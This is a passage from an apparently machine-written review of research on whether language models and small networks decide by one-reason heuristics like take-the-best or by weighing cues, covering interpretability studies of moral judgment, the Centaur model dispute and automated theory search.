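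Take-the-best and the weights of 4, 2 and 1 produce the same choices, so nobody could use those choices to train one network to follow take-the-best and another to weigh the cues. Weights of 3, 2 and 2 would produce different choices from take-the-best, but a network could still reproduce them in some third way, such as by memorizing all 28 pairs. Inspecting the trained network's weights doesn't help much either. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) contrasts a network designed by hand to follow an algorithm with one that learned the same task, whose weights give no insight into whether it follows the algorithm.

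Lindner and colleagues build transformers without training them. Their compiler, Tracr, converts readable instructions into a transformer's weights. One example model computes what share of the letters so far are an "x". Its first component marks every "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. Because the researchers wrote these steps into the weights, they know how the model produces its output.

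A researcher could compile take-the-best and the weighted additive rule in the same way, but the programs would need to keep the comparison of ages and the treatment of drinking in separate components. Tracr turns some steps into lookup tables and merges some consecutive steps. If it merged all the steps of a rule, the network would contain a single table listing the choice for every combination of cues, and that table would be the same for both rules.

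Compiled networks also differ from trained ones in structure. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable has its own reserved space, whereas a trained network may pack many features into the same numbers. A method that works on compiled networks may therefore fail on trained ones.

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to match known circuits, 85 of which came from Tracr programs. To shape how each network reached its answers as well as the answers themselves, they swapped activity between inputs in both the circuit and the network during training, and penalized the network whenever its output didn't change as the circuit's did.

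An earlier version of this training produced networks that passed every swap test even though parts that corresponded to nothing in the circuit still affected the output. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by also swapping activity in those parts and penalizing any change in the output. Testing only the components named in a hypothesis can miss such effects. For example, a network could pass every swap test for take-the-best on its age components while information about drinking affected the answer through a component that nobody had examined.

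Different methods have already given different results on the benchmark. When Gupta and colleagues replaced a component's activity with its average, only components in the true circuit affected the output. When they set the activity to zero, other components also seemed to matter. This could mean that the circuits weren't perfectly clean, but it also fits the common view that setting activity to zero is unreliable.

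*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) comes closest to the problem of telling apart two rules with the same output. The networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for this task by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and used Gupta and colleagues' technique to generate 100 networks for each algorithm. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers hardly distinguished them.

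Sun and Toneva tested, in effect, whether one network's hidden states resemble another's as closely as they resemble those of its own variants. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. The scores therefore distinguished the algorithms and showed which ones were related.

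Someone studying moral choice could do the same with take-the-best and the weighted additive rule, by building 100 networks that use each rule and checking whether the margin test, patching and partial doses correctly identify each network's rule. These networks would receive the cues as symbols, while a language model has to extract them from sentences, and its choices can also reflect what it learned about age and alcohol in training. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues treat small networks as a minimum standard. A method that can't find the right circuit in a small network is unlikely to work in a large model, and even a method that passes this test may still fail there.

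## What has been found inside models that make moral judgments

Researchers built known rules into the test networks in the previous section. Nobody knows beforehand how a language model judges a theft or a rude remark. A few teams have examined the internal activity of models that make moral judgments. The largest of these studies first examined whether moral judgment has its own mechanisms inside the model, a question that comes before any about cues.

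### One circuit for many kinds of judgment

A language model given the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" assigns some probability to "justified" as the next word and some to "wrong". Researchers can find attention heads that shift this balance, but those heads are not necessarily specific to morality. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, point out that the prompt is about a moral matter, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A head that shifts the balance could be responding to any of these three properties.

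To separate these explanations, they wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by only a word or so. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs involve a different norm, such as prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip) or etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party). The rest are descriptive and don't judge anyone's conduct, such as a pair about a harvest after steady rain or after a drought. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept the 227 on which the annotators largely agreed: 80 moral pairs, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive ones. They showed each pair, with and without the word "morally", to 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

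Using an earlier set of pairs, they had picked the ten heads in each model that best separated moral from neutral cases. For each new pair, they copied one head's output from the better version into the worse one and measured how far the answer moved. If *e₁* is the effect of the first head and the model has *n* heads, that head's share of the total is

share = |e₁| / (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|)

The heads' effects need to be compared as shares because almost every head has a larger raw effect on moral prompts than on the original neutral ones. In the smallest Llama model, comparing raw effects identified 442 of the 512 heads as "moral".

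The ten heads' share was about the same for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms, though it should have been larger for moral pairs if the heads specialized in morality. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96).

The models also depended on these heads about equally for both kinds of pair. Replacing the heads' output with its average removed a median of 23% of the models' preference for the better version of a moral pair and 28% for pairs about other norms. The researchers then tried 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a collection that includes "I smothered the crying baby in my arms". Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten heads chosen at random.

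The heads mattered even when something good or bad just happened to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Liga and colleagues therefore describe them as part of a general evaluation circuit. The ten heads are only the core of that circuit, since removing them left most of the preference intact.

The models can still distinguish morality from manners. When a prompt ended with "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the standard the annotators had chosen in 81 to 92% of cases. A classifier identified the standard from the ten heads' output 83% of the time, but it did equally well with ten random heads. The models seem to encode much of this information without using it. In seven of the eight models tested, removing or exchanging the direction that encodes it weakened moral preferences by only 2 to 11%.

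### What the circuit says about using few cues

The number of heads in a circuit doesn't show how many cues a model uses. Liga and colleagues found that the ten heads read the words that differ between the two versions, the rest of the phrase, and the word "morally", but the researchers can't say what any head computes from these words.

The pairs also couldn't show whether a model decides by one reason or weighs several, because the two versions of a pair differ in only one respect, such as how much a patient drinks. Take-the-best would decide by that difference, and so would any weighted rule that gives it some weight.

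The study is relevant to Gigerenzer's proposition that moral behavior relies on the same processes as other social behavior. In these models, judgments about theft and judgments about bad manners use many of the same internal mechanisms. But Osman and Wiegmann's rival account also predicts this, so the finding doesn't favor the heuristics account over theirs.

This result may not extend to choices such as who gets a kidney. When the researchers presented the two versions as options A and B and asked each model to choose, removing the ten heads still reduced the preference in moral pairs by a median of 24%. But it reduced the preference more than removing any of the random sets did in only 6 of the 14 models, and in two models the preference grew. Some models may use a different mechanism to choose between options than to call an act right or wrong.

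An experimenter could adapt this design to test for heuristics by varying two features of a case independently. For example, someone might steal or buy medicine, either for a dying child or to resell at a profit. If the model followed a fast-and-frugal tree that checks first for theft and condemns it, the purpose would not affect its judgment of the theft. Copying the activity that encodes the purpose from one theft version to the other would then leave the model's margin between "justified" and "wrong" unchanged. If the margin moved, the model would be using the purpose as well.

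### Parts that respond to a word

Besides attention heads, Liga and colleagues examined features, the components into which a sparse autoencoder splits a model's hidden states. Some features were much more active for moral prompts than for neutral ones, but the moral prompts ended in "is morally" and the neutral ones in phrases such as "is typically".

The new pairs showed that the features mostly responded to the word "morally". They were 70 to 99% as active for phrases like "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for moral phrases with the same ending. Without "morally", their activity on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33% of its earlier level. Ending the prompt with "socially" instead produced about half the activity. Tests on the original prompts alone might have suggested that the features represented moral concepts.

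The same caution applies to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026), an exploratory study of a single model. The researchers gave the model 54 moral prompts and used a tool called Transluce to list its active neurons, with descriptions written by another AI system. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. Many of the more prominent descriptions concerned the setting of the story, such as medicine or the law.

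In 16 versions of the trolley problem, pulling a lever would save five people and kill one, and only the identities of the people changed. In seven of these versions, the five most active neurons without an ethics label included one described as responding to someone pulling a lever or trigger. That neuron was in the top five in only one of 15 versions that varied how the trolley was diverted. This difference is unsurprising if the neuron responds to the word "lever", which every prompt in the first group contained.

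Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a prompt's vocabulary may determine which features dominate, and that the model then forms its answer within that frame. They present this as a hypothesis because they didn't change any internal activity. They also kept only one response per prompt. Their activity scores combined the prompt with the model's answer, so an "ethics" neuron could have been responding to the model's own moral language. The study identifies words that might act as cues but doesn't show whether any of them affected a verdict.

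### Trading points against pain

Pain is a useful cue because an experimenter can set its strength. Keeling and colleagues reported in 2024 that some language models give up points in a game to avoid pain described in the prompt, and give up more points as the pain gets worse. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) looked for the internal basis of such choices in Gemma-2-9B-it.

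They told the model to choose 1, 2 or 3 and maximize its points, with each number worth that many points. In some prompts, choosing 3 also brought "a momentary feeling of pain". In others, choosing 2 brought pleasure. They gave the intensity as a number from 1 to 10 or in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain or "exhilarating" for pleasure. The table shows how often the model chose 2 and how often it chose 3, leaving out a few unclear answers.

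| Added to the prompt | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 100% |
| Pain for choosing 3, as a number | 99% | 0% |
| Pain for choosing 3, in words | 98% | 1% |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, as a number | 98% | 1% |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, in words | 0% | 99% |

The model avoided pain at nearly every intensity. This would happen if it checked for pain first and considered points only when there was none, or if it weighed the two and counted even the mildest pain as more than one point. Neither explanation easily fits the pleasure results, since pleasure rated 1 out of 10 was usually enough to change the choice but "exhilarating" pleasure was not. The model may have been responding to the presence of a rating, perhaps by treating it as extra points.

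Probes separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly from the first or second layer onward. This is weak evidence that they detected anything beyond vocabulary, because the prompts in one group contain "pain" where the others contain "pleasure". Bianco and Shiller's word-counting baseline scored only 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is puzzling because that one word should be enough to separate the groups. Probes could also read intensity, most clearly from the output of attention layers. At the last word position, the best probes accounted for about 80% of the variation in numerical pain ratings. But the researchers fitted and scored the probes on the same prompts, so the figure for new prompts is probably lower.

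The causal effects were much smaller. The model's average margin for 2 over 3 was 1.25, which means a 78% probability of choosing 2. Removing the direction that separates pleasure from pain at layer 15 lowered the margin to 1.125 and the probability to 75%. Adding large amounts of that direction to the attention output at layer 14 had the strongest effect and could move the probability as high as 96% or as low as 28%. Small additions to the main stream of hidden states did almost nothing, and at layer 13 the effect was reversed. Bianco and Shiller warn that very large additions may push the model into states it never reaches in normal use.

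The study concludes that the influence of pain and pleasure is spread over many components. But it examined only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, so the main comparison of pain and points could take place in later layers.

The experiment can't show how the model combines intensity with points, because option 3 was always worth one point more than option 2. Offering 30 or 300 points for the painful option would show whether any number of points can outweigh mild pain. If the model still refused, the margin test could show whether the points had any influence. The pain would also have to be someone else's for the choice to be clearly moral.

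### A small network trained on moral choices

Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a small transformer with 104,000 parameters on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a driverless car should spare. To avoid the complications of language, they gave it only the number of each of 23 types of character, such as doctors, children, criminals and cats, on each side of the dilemma. It correctly predicted the human choice in 77% of cases it had not seen in training.

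The researchers estimated how much each type of character affected the network's choices, with the sizes of the groups held constant. A pregnant woman on one side raised the probability of sparing that side by 12 percentage points, and a criminal lowered it by 10. They then gave each type a weight *w*, with a man set at 1, and scored each dilemma by

S = w₁(L₁ − R₁) + w₂(L₂ − R₂) + … + w₂₃(L₂₃ − R₂₃)

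where *L₁* and *R₁* are the numbers of the first type on the left and on the right. This is a weighted additive rule, and it agreed with the network in 92.1% of cases. Always naming the more common side would have agreed in 77.7%.

Goel and colleagues also searched for neurons that encode the result of this sum. They found 45 in a layer of 256, from which a simple classifier could tell which side had the higher score about 95% of the time. But switching off these neurons reduced the agreement only from 92.1% to 90.8%, so the network hardly depends on them. Other neurons might encode the same information, or the network might reach similar choices without using the sum.

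The high agreement supports the claim that a weighted rule fits the network's choices. It doesn't count against take-the-best, because the researchers didn't test that or any other rival rule. They also derived the weights from the network's own comparisons of characters, which favors the weighted rule. The network learned from many people's choices, and those choices, combined, can look like weighing even if each person uses only one cue.

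They also report that the distinction between criminals and law-abiding people arises in the first layer and the distinction between humans and animals in the second. They base this on correlations between attention and the network's preferences and didn't test it by changing the attention, so it is more a lead for further work than a finding about how the network decides.

### Two meanings of "heuristic"

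Researchers who study the internals of language models often say that the models use heuristics, but they usually mean something very different from what Gigerenzer means. The phrase "bag of heuristics" became well known through *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which examined how models such as Llama 3 solve problems like 226 − 68 without writing out any steps. A model could have memorized the answers or learned a procedure like the one children learn at school.

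The model's arithmetic depended on a small set of neurons, about 200 per layer in the second half of the network, and most of these responded to a simple pattern. One neuron was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as the first number being even.

An invented example shows how such neurons could produce an exact answer. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 140 to 160, and a third to every number ending in 8. Only 158 gets all three points, so the model answers 158 without any neuron doing the subtraction.

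Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the problems that fit the pattern by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. The model still solved many of them because other patterns also supported the right answer. The problems that the model got wrong had enough relevant neurons, but those neurons together boosted the correct answer slightly less than on the problems it got right.

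In a follow-up, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether the same neurons work on other kinds of prompt. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code, and found a core set of neurons that the models used for all three forms. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, they copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

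The three forms evidently share neurons that help produce the answer. But these neurons act late in the calculation and directly promote particular numbers, so copying their activity is close to copying the answer, and the repair doesn't explain what went wrong in the failed run. The neurons' roles were only partly stable across the forms. In the largest model, an average of 31% of the neurons fell into exactly the same pattern categories in all three forms, although the categories overlapped considerably.

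In psychology, a heuristic such as take-the-best is the whole decision process, whereas in the arithmetic studies each heuristic is one small detector and the answer depends on the total from many of them. This is much closer to a weighted additive rule than to a decision based on one reason. Usage also varies within psychology, since *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* counts even the weighted additive rule among the three classic heuristics. A report that a model "relies on heuristics" is therefore not evidence that it ignores cues.

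It isn't evidence against take-the-best either, because the two descriptions can apply at different levels. A model might use dozens of neurons, each tuned to a different range of ages, to work out which patient is younger, and then give that patient the kidney regardless of the other cues. It would be choosing between patients by a one-reason rule, even though its neurons formed a bag of heuristics.

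### The missing test

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how cues combine inside a model, using comparisons of lengths and weights. Seven models answered questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. A model could convert both lengths to one unit and compare them, or it could use two rough cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger.

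A simple formula using only the direction of each cue (which number was larger and which unit was larger) accounted for 82% of the variation in the preferences of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The exact difference in length accounted for 69%. In the closest comparisons, the formula accounted for 76% and the exact difference for 2%. The researchers then located the parts of the hidden states that lined up with the differences in number and unit, and replaced their contents with those from other questions. These replacements changed the answer in the way the two-cue account predicts, and did so more reliably than the same procedure applied to the converted lengths.

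Sasaki and colleagues didn't test take-the-best, but their results count against a strict version of it. A rule that checks the unit first would rank 1 m as longer than 9,000 cm, and one that checks the number first would rank 9 cm as longer than 1 m. The models were usually right when the lengths were far apart, and their errors were concentrated where number and unit almost cancel out, so they must have used both. They may handle close comparisons differently. When the units differ in these cases, the two cues always point to opposite answers, so the good fit of the rough cues suggests that the model consistently favors one.

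As of December 2026, no published study seems to have tested take-the-best against a weighted additive rule inside a model on moral cases. Freedman and Toni came close in their study of choices between drugs and policies, but they analyzed only the models' outputs. The table shows what each internal study contributes and what it would need to become such a test.

| Study | What it bears on | What is missing |
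|---|---|---|
| Liga and colleagues | Whether moral and other judgments share a process | Cases where two cues conflict |
| Bianco and Shiller | Whether one cue decides regardless of its strength | Different numbers of points |
| Goel and colleagues | How well a weighted sum fits moral choices | Any rival to the weighted sum |
| Dasdan and colleagues | Which words in a moral prompt might act as cues | Changes to internal activity |
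| Nikankin and colleagues | How many small detectors produce one answer | Moral cases and separate cues |
| Sasaki and colleagues | How two cues combine | Moral cases and a one-reason rule |

Sasaki and colleagues' method could be applied to patients, with age and drinking in place of number and unit. But they scored each swap by the model's answer, and telling take-the-best from weights of 4, 2 and 1 would require scoring it by the margin.

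Goel and colleagues' network would be a convenient place to begin. Its code is public, it receives its cues as separate symbols, and it is small enough for researchers to test every neuron. Large language models would be harder to study, because the experimenter would first have to find where they represent each cue.

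## What results from AI can say about people

Suppose someone runs the missing test and finds a language model that gives the kidney to the younger patient and ignores drinking and health whenever the ages differ. That result could support three conclusions, which need different premises:

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| This model uses take-the-best | Tests on this model that rule out weighing, such as margins and changes to internal activity |
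| Take-the-best could produce such choices | A system known to follow the rule, and a check that it makes the choices in question |
| People use take-the-best | Evidence from people, or evidence that people and the model share a process on this task |

A ten-line program can show, without a language model, that take-the-best could produce the choices. That result is still evidence against the claim that the choices are too sophisticated for a simple rule.

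The conclusion about people is much harder to reach from a model, because it requires showing that the model and people choose by the same process. Matching choices can't show this, as the 4-2-1 weights illustrate.

### Why a result may not carry over

Language models learn from text that people wrote, much of it about who deserves help and why. A model trained on many such judgments may reproduce them without deciding the way the writers did. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, warn against the "ascription fallacy". Someone commits it by explaining an AI system's output with the theory that explains the same output in people, even though the system and people produce it by different mechanisms.

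Models also lack some of the limits that are thought to make people rely on few cues. Someone comparing two patients has to look up each fact, remember it and relate it to the others, so deciding by age alone saves work. A language model processes the whole description even if its choice depends only on age. If people use one cue because considering a second takes more effort, that reason doesn't apply to a model.

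Saving effort is only part of the fast-and-frugal account, though. Dividing investments equally beat the optimizing method because data were scarce, and a faster computer wouldn't have changed that. An AI system that learns from sparse data may do well with a simple rule for the same reason a person does, so results from AI are more relevant to this part of the account than to the part about saving effort.

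An early comparison of people and models illustrates the difficulty. In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested whether people follow a simple rule when the stakes are low and reason with more effort when they are high. They gave 200 people and three language models one of two dilemmas. In one, a doctor has ten patients waiting, and the first in line is never the sickest. The symptoms were mild to moderate in the low-stakes version and moderate to severe in the high-stakes one.

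When the stakes were high, people rated treating the first patient in line as less acceptable (4.0 instead of 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7) and treating someone else first as more acceptable (5.4 instead of 4.2). GPT-4's ratings moved in the same directions, from 7.0 to 6.5 and from 3.4 to 4.8. But when asked whom the doctor should treat first, GPT-4 always chose the first patient in line. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral showed no significant effect of stakes in this dilemma.

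GPT-4 gave its ratings as single numbers, so following the rule would have saved it almost no effort. It may simply have learned that severe symptoms justify skipping the line. The human result is ambiguous too, because a person who always weighs the rule against the harm would also find skipping the line more acceptable when patients are sicker. Wu and colleagues recognize that we cannot reliably infer the mechanism behind judgments from the judgments alone. This problem remains even though all three models are now obsolete.

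### The dispute over Centaur

Centaur is the best-known attempt to make a language model stand in for people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, with more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people. They built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B to predict those choices.

Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the responses of participants whose data had been left out of its training. The figure was 57% for psychologists' models of the individual tasks and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in kinds of experiment that were absent from its training data, including one on moral decisions.

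Critics accept that Centaur predicts well. But in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that successful prediction doesn't imply successful explanation, and that nobody had tested the model severely. They add that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, they found in their own tests that its short-term memory and reaction times were very unlike people's.

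Part of Centaur's success may come from patterns in the order of people's choices. People often repeat or alternate their answers, and a model can use this to predict their choices without any information about the task. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu report in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025) that Centaur still beat the psychologists' models when its input left out the task, but did worse than those models on some tasks when its input left out earlier choices.

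Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks where Centaur had done best, one of which involved judgments from several cues. They either removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the past choices, Centaur beat those models on two.

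Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. The misleading instruction is weak evidence for this, because the rest of the text showed that the participant wasn't obeying it, and Centaur was supposed to predict that participant's choices. The result with only past choices is stronger evidence, because a model that needs no information about the cues can hardly be using them the way people do, at least in those two tasks. But Centaur predicted better with the full text, so it also used information about the task.

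Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than behaving like that person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one of two options gives a reward 80% of the time for 50 rounds and 20% of the time after that. A program that always predicts a player will repeat their last choice will be right in most rounds. But if it plays by itself, it will stick with the first option after the switch, when people would change. Centaur predicted choices in this game better than Llama did, but in some runs it never adapted to the switch.

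Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur could learn almost any regular pattern of behavior. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but researchers could train Centaur on data in which they do. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted human responses in economic games better than those of an artificial agent (64% against 35%). This shows that the finished model is tuned to people, but it doesn't answer the objection, which concerns what the same method could have learned from other data.

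Other systems can match Centaur's predictive accuracy. Da Pelo and colleagues gave several language models a description of a standard learning task without training them on it, and some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a program called GeCCo, which uses a language model to write short, readable models of behavior. These models matched or exceeded Centaur's accuracy. At most one of these very different systems can work the way people do, and predictive accuracy can't show which one, if any, does.

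### Are people combining heuristics or weighing cues?

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to study heuristics directly. In an older experiment, people chose between two products that four experts rated as good or bad. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and use the best expert to break ties. This strategy predicted choices better than take-the-best, tallying or a weighted additive rule, but not as well as Centaur.

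The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the new rule missed. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert favored it. A weighted average of tallying and take-the-best accounted for these choices and fitted the data as well as Centaur did. Binz and colleagues concluded that people combine heuristics and don't follow a weighted additive strategy.

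That conclusion depends on how they wrote the rules. They represented take-the-best by the non-compensatory weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and tallying by four weights of 1. Averaging the two sets equally gives 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. Such a combination is itself a weighted additive rule. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* describes the model as analogous to its own theory of how people weight cues.

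Binz and colleagues rejected a weighted additive rule with fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Under those weights, one expert can never outvote two. If the weights were measured from chance (0.5), as in Glöckner's design, they would be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the best expert would outvote the two weakest by 0.4 to 0.3. The researchers took choices of this kind as a reason to mix heuristics.

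### An automated search for theories

*Closing the Loop* compares these rules more systematically. Its system, AutoCog, starts with two theories written as computer programs. A language model designs an experiment for which the theories should predict different choices, and people recruited online take part. The system compares each theory's simulated choices with the participants' choices, a language model rewrites the weaker theory, and the cycle repeats.

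The researchers first tested AutoCog, an automated search for theories, on choices generated by known rules. The theories it found matched the true rule's choices much more closely than the ones it started with. But a language model rated the similarity between their mechanisms and the true ones at only 0.70 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Although AutoCog can design its own experiments, it found the right behavior more reliably than the right process.

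The researchers then ran AutoCog for five cycles with 250 people, using experts who rated products as good or bad. It started from take-the-best and a weighted additive rule. The winning theory raises the reliability of each expert, *v*, to a power *a* that differs between people:

weight = vᵃ

If *a* is 0, all weights are 1 and the rule is tallying. If *a* is 1, the weights are the reliabilities. With *a* = 5 and experts who are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, the weights are about 0.59, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.08. The first is larger than the other three combined, so the rule makes the same choices as take-the-best.

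The researchers measured error as the average squared difference between predicted and actual shares of people choosing an option. On an older experiment that AutoCog had not used, the error was 0.038 for the new theory, 0.054 for the weighted additive rule, 0.076 for take-the-best and 0.078 for tallying. In a rival theory from the same search, people switch between take-the-best and weighing, much as the adaptive toolbox suggests. Across AutoCog's own ten experiments, the rival theory's error was about five times that of the new theory (0.048 against 0.010).

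This is good evidence that neither take-the-best nor tallying describes everyone, but weaker evidence about individuals, because the error measure uses group percentages, which may not show that different people are using different simple rules. The failure of one theory of switching doesn't rule out others, such as one in which specific features of the problem trigger each heuristic.

A second run used graded ratings, such as 4 out of 5. AutoCog started from take-the-best and tallying and ended with two theories that fitted equally well. In the first, each extra point counts for less, so a step from 0 to 1 matters more than a step from 4 to 5. In the second, people use a threshold to judge each rating satisfactory or not, then add up the weighted results. This threshold resembles those that people described in the kidney interviews.

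The researchers preregistered a test of diminishing returns with new participants. When one product was better by a step low on the scale and the other by an equal step high on it, people chose the first 58% of the time. Shifting the same differences up the scale weakened their effect by only 3 percentage points (95% interval −0.3 to 6.1). On problems designed to separate the theories, diminishing returns also matched people's choices more often than take-the-best, tallying or ordinary weighing did. But the researchers didn't test diminishing returns against the threshold theory, and people with low thresholds would also respond more to differences at the bottom of the scale.

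### From simulated people to real ones

The best evidence for transfer comes from *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. The researchers ran AutoCog for 25 cycles on graded ratings, with Centaur making all the choices, and then tested the resulting theories on the ten experiments from the second human run.

| Theory | Found using | Error on the human experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | People | 0.018 |
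| Threshold for each rating | People | 0.018 |
| Search that can stop early, otherwise weighing | Centaur | 0.021 |
| Differences judged relative to the largest one | Centaur | 0.034 |
| Take-the-best | Earlier research | 0.110 |
| Tallying | Earlier research | 0.161 |

An error of 0.021 means that predictions typically missed the actual share by about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 for take-the-best. The theories found using human data had an advantage because AutoCog had developed them on these same ten experiments. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary weighted additive rule, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from weighing alone.

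*Sparks* explains the success by noting that Centaur only needed to resemble people in the ways that distinguish the competing theories. Suppose one theory predicts that 80% of people will choose a product, another predicts 30%, and the true figure is 75%. A simulator that produces 65% is still closer to the right theory's prediction. Centaur's errors matter more when the theories make similar predictions. They could also lead AutoCog to a theory that fits Centaur but not people, and only human data can reveal that.

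Here, a theory did carry over from an AI to people. The simulated choices suggested the theory and the human choices supported it, so the argument doesn't assume that the AI and people share a process. Centaur had also learned from people doing a simpler version of the same task, so the result shows how well it preserves patterns from human data. A language model without that training might be less useful.

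The human data still do not show which process people use. In one of the theories found using Centaur, people check cues in order and can stop early, as in take-the-best, whereas in diminishing returns they use every cue. The two theories' errors were 0.021 and 0.018 respectively, a difference well within the measurement uncertainty.

Researchers could use the same method to look for theories of moral choice. However, *Sparks* recommends switching to human participants when experiments move far from Centaur's training data, and that data contained none of the kind of moral decisions that Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on. Centaur could suggest cases in which theories of kidney allocation disagree, but its answers in those cases would deserve less trust than its answers on tasks closer to its training data.

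### Building moral heuristics into AI

Researchers can also build heuristics into AI. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from contractualism, the view that the right action is one that the people affected would agree to under fair conditions. Because working out such an agreement takes time and information, they propose giving AI systems a set of methods that approximate it with less of both, such as simulating a negotiation, asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or applying a stored rule.

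The system should choose the method *m* with the highest expected value of

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N − C

where *Δu₁* is how much the first person gains from the arrangement that the method produces, compared with not cooperating, and *C* is the cost of using the method. Suppose a stored rule would leave each of two people 2 units better off at a cost of 0.5, while a simulated negotiation would leave each 3 units better off at a cost of 6. The rule scores 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 and the negotiation 9 − 6 = 3, so the system should apply the rule. If all the gains double, the scores become 15.5 and 30, and it should simulate the negotiation.

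Levine and colleagues treat a heuristic as an approximation that gives up accuracy to save effort, whereas Gigerenzer argues that a heuristic can be more accurate than a method that uses all the information. Their formula also reintroduces Pascal's calculation, this time to choose a method. A system that could estimate everyone's gains under each method would already know much of what the heuristics were meant to save it from working out.

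The models in their experiment didn't calculate this formula. The researchers gave four models 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague nobody can reach. Applying the usual rule gave the right answer in half of the cases, while in the rest, breaking it would benefit everyone involved. The researchers told the models to follow rules in one prompt, to simulate a negotiation in another, and in a third to choose between these methods by considering the stakes and how unusual the case was. In a fourth, they asked only for an answer.

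Models that followed rules used few words and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Those that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but used the most words. Models that could choose the method fell in between, and the smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most from being given the choice. However, the researchers had defined the right answers as what a simulated negotiation would recommend, so the prompt that asked for one had a built-in advantage.

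An experiment like this tests how well a heuristic performs. It can't show that people use the heuristic, because the researchers chose the methods and told the models to use them.

A rule's good performance can make it somewhat more plausible that people use it, since people may learn rules that work. But several rules often work about equally well, and rules that always make the same choices perform identically.

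Researchers can also use a built system to find cases where two rules disagree, then give those cases to human participants. A short program is better for this than a language model with instructions, because other cues may influence the model's answer even when it is told to use only one.
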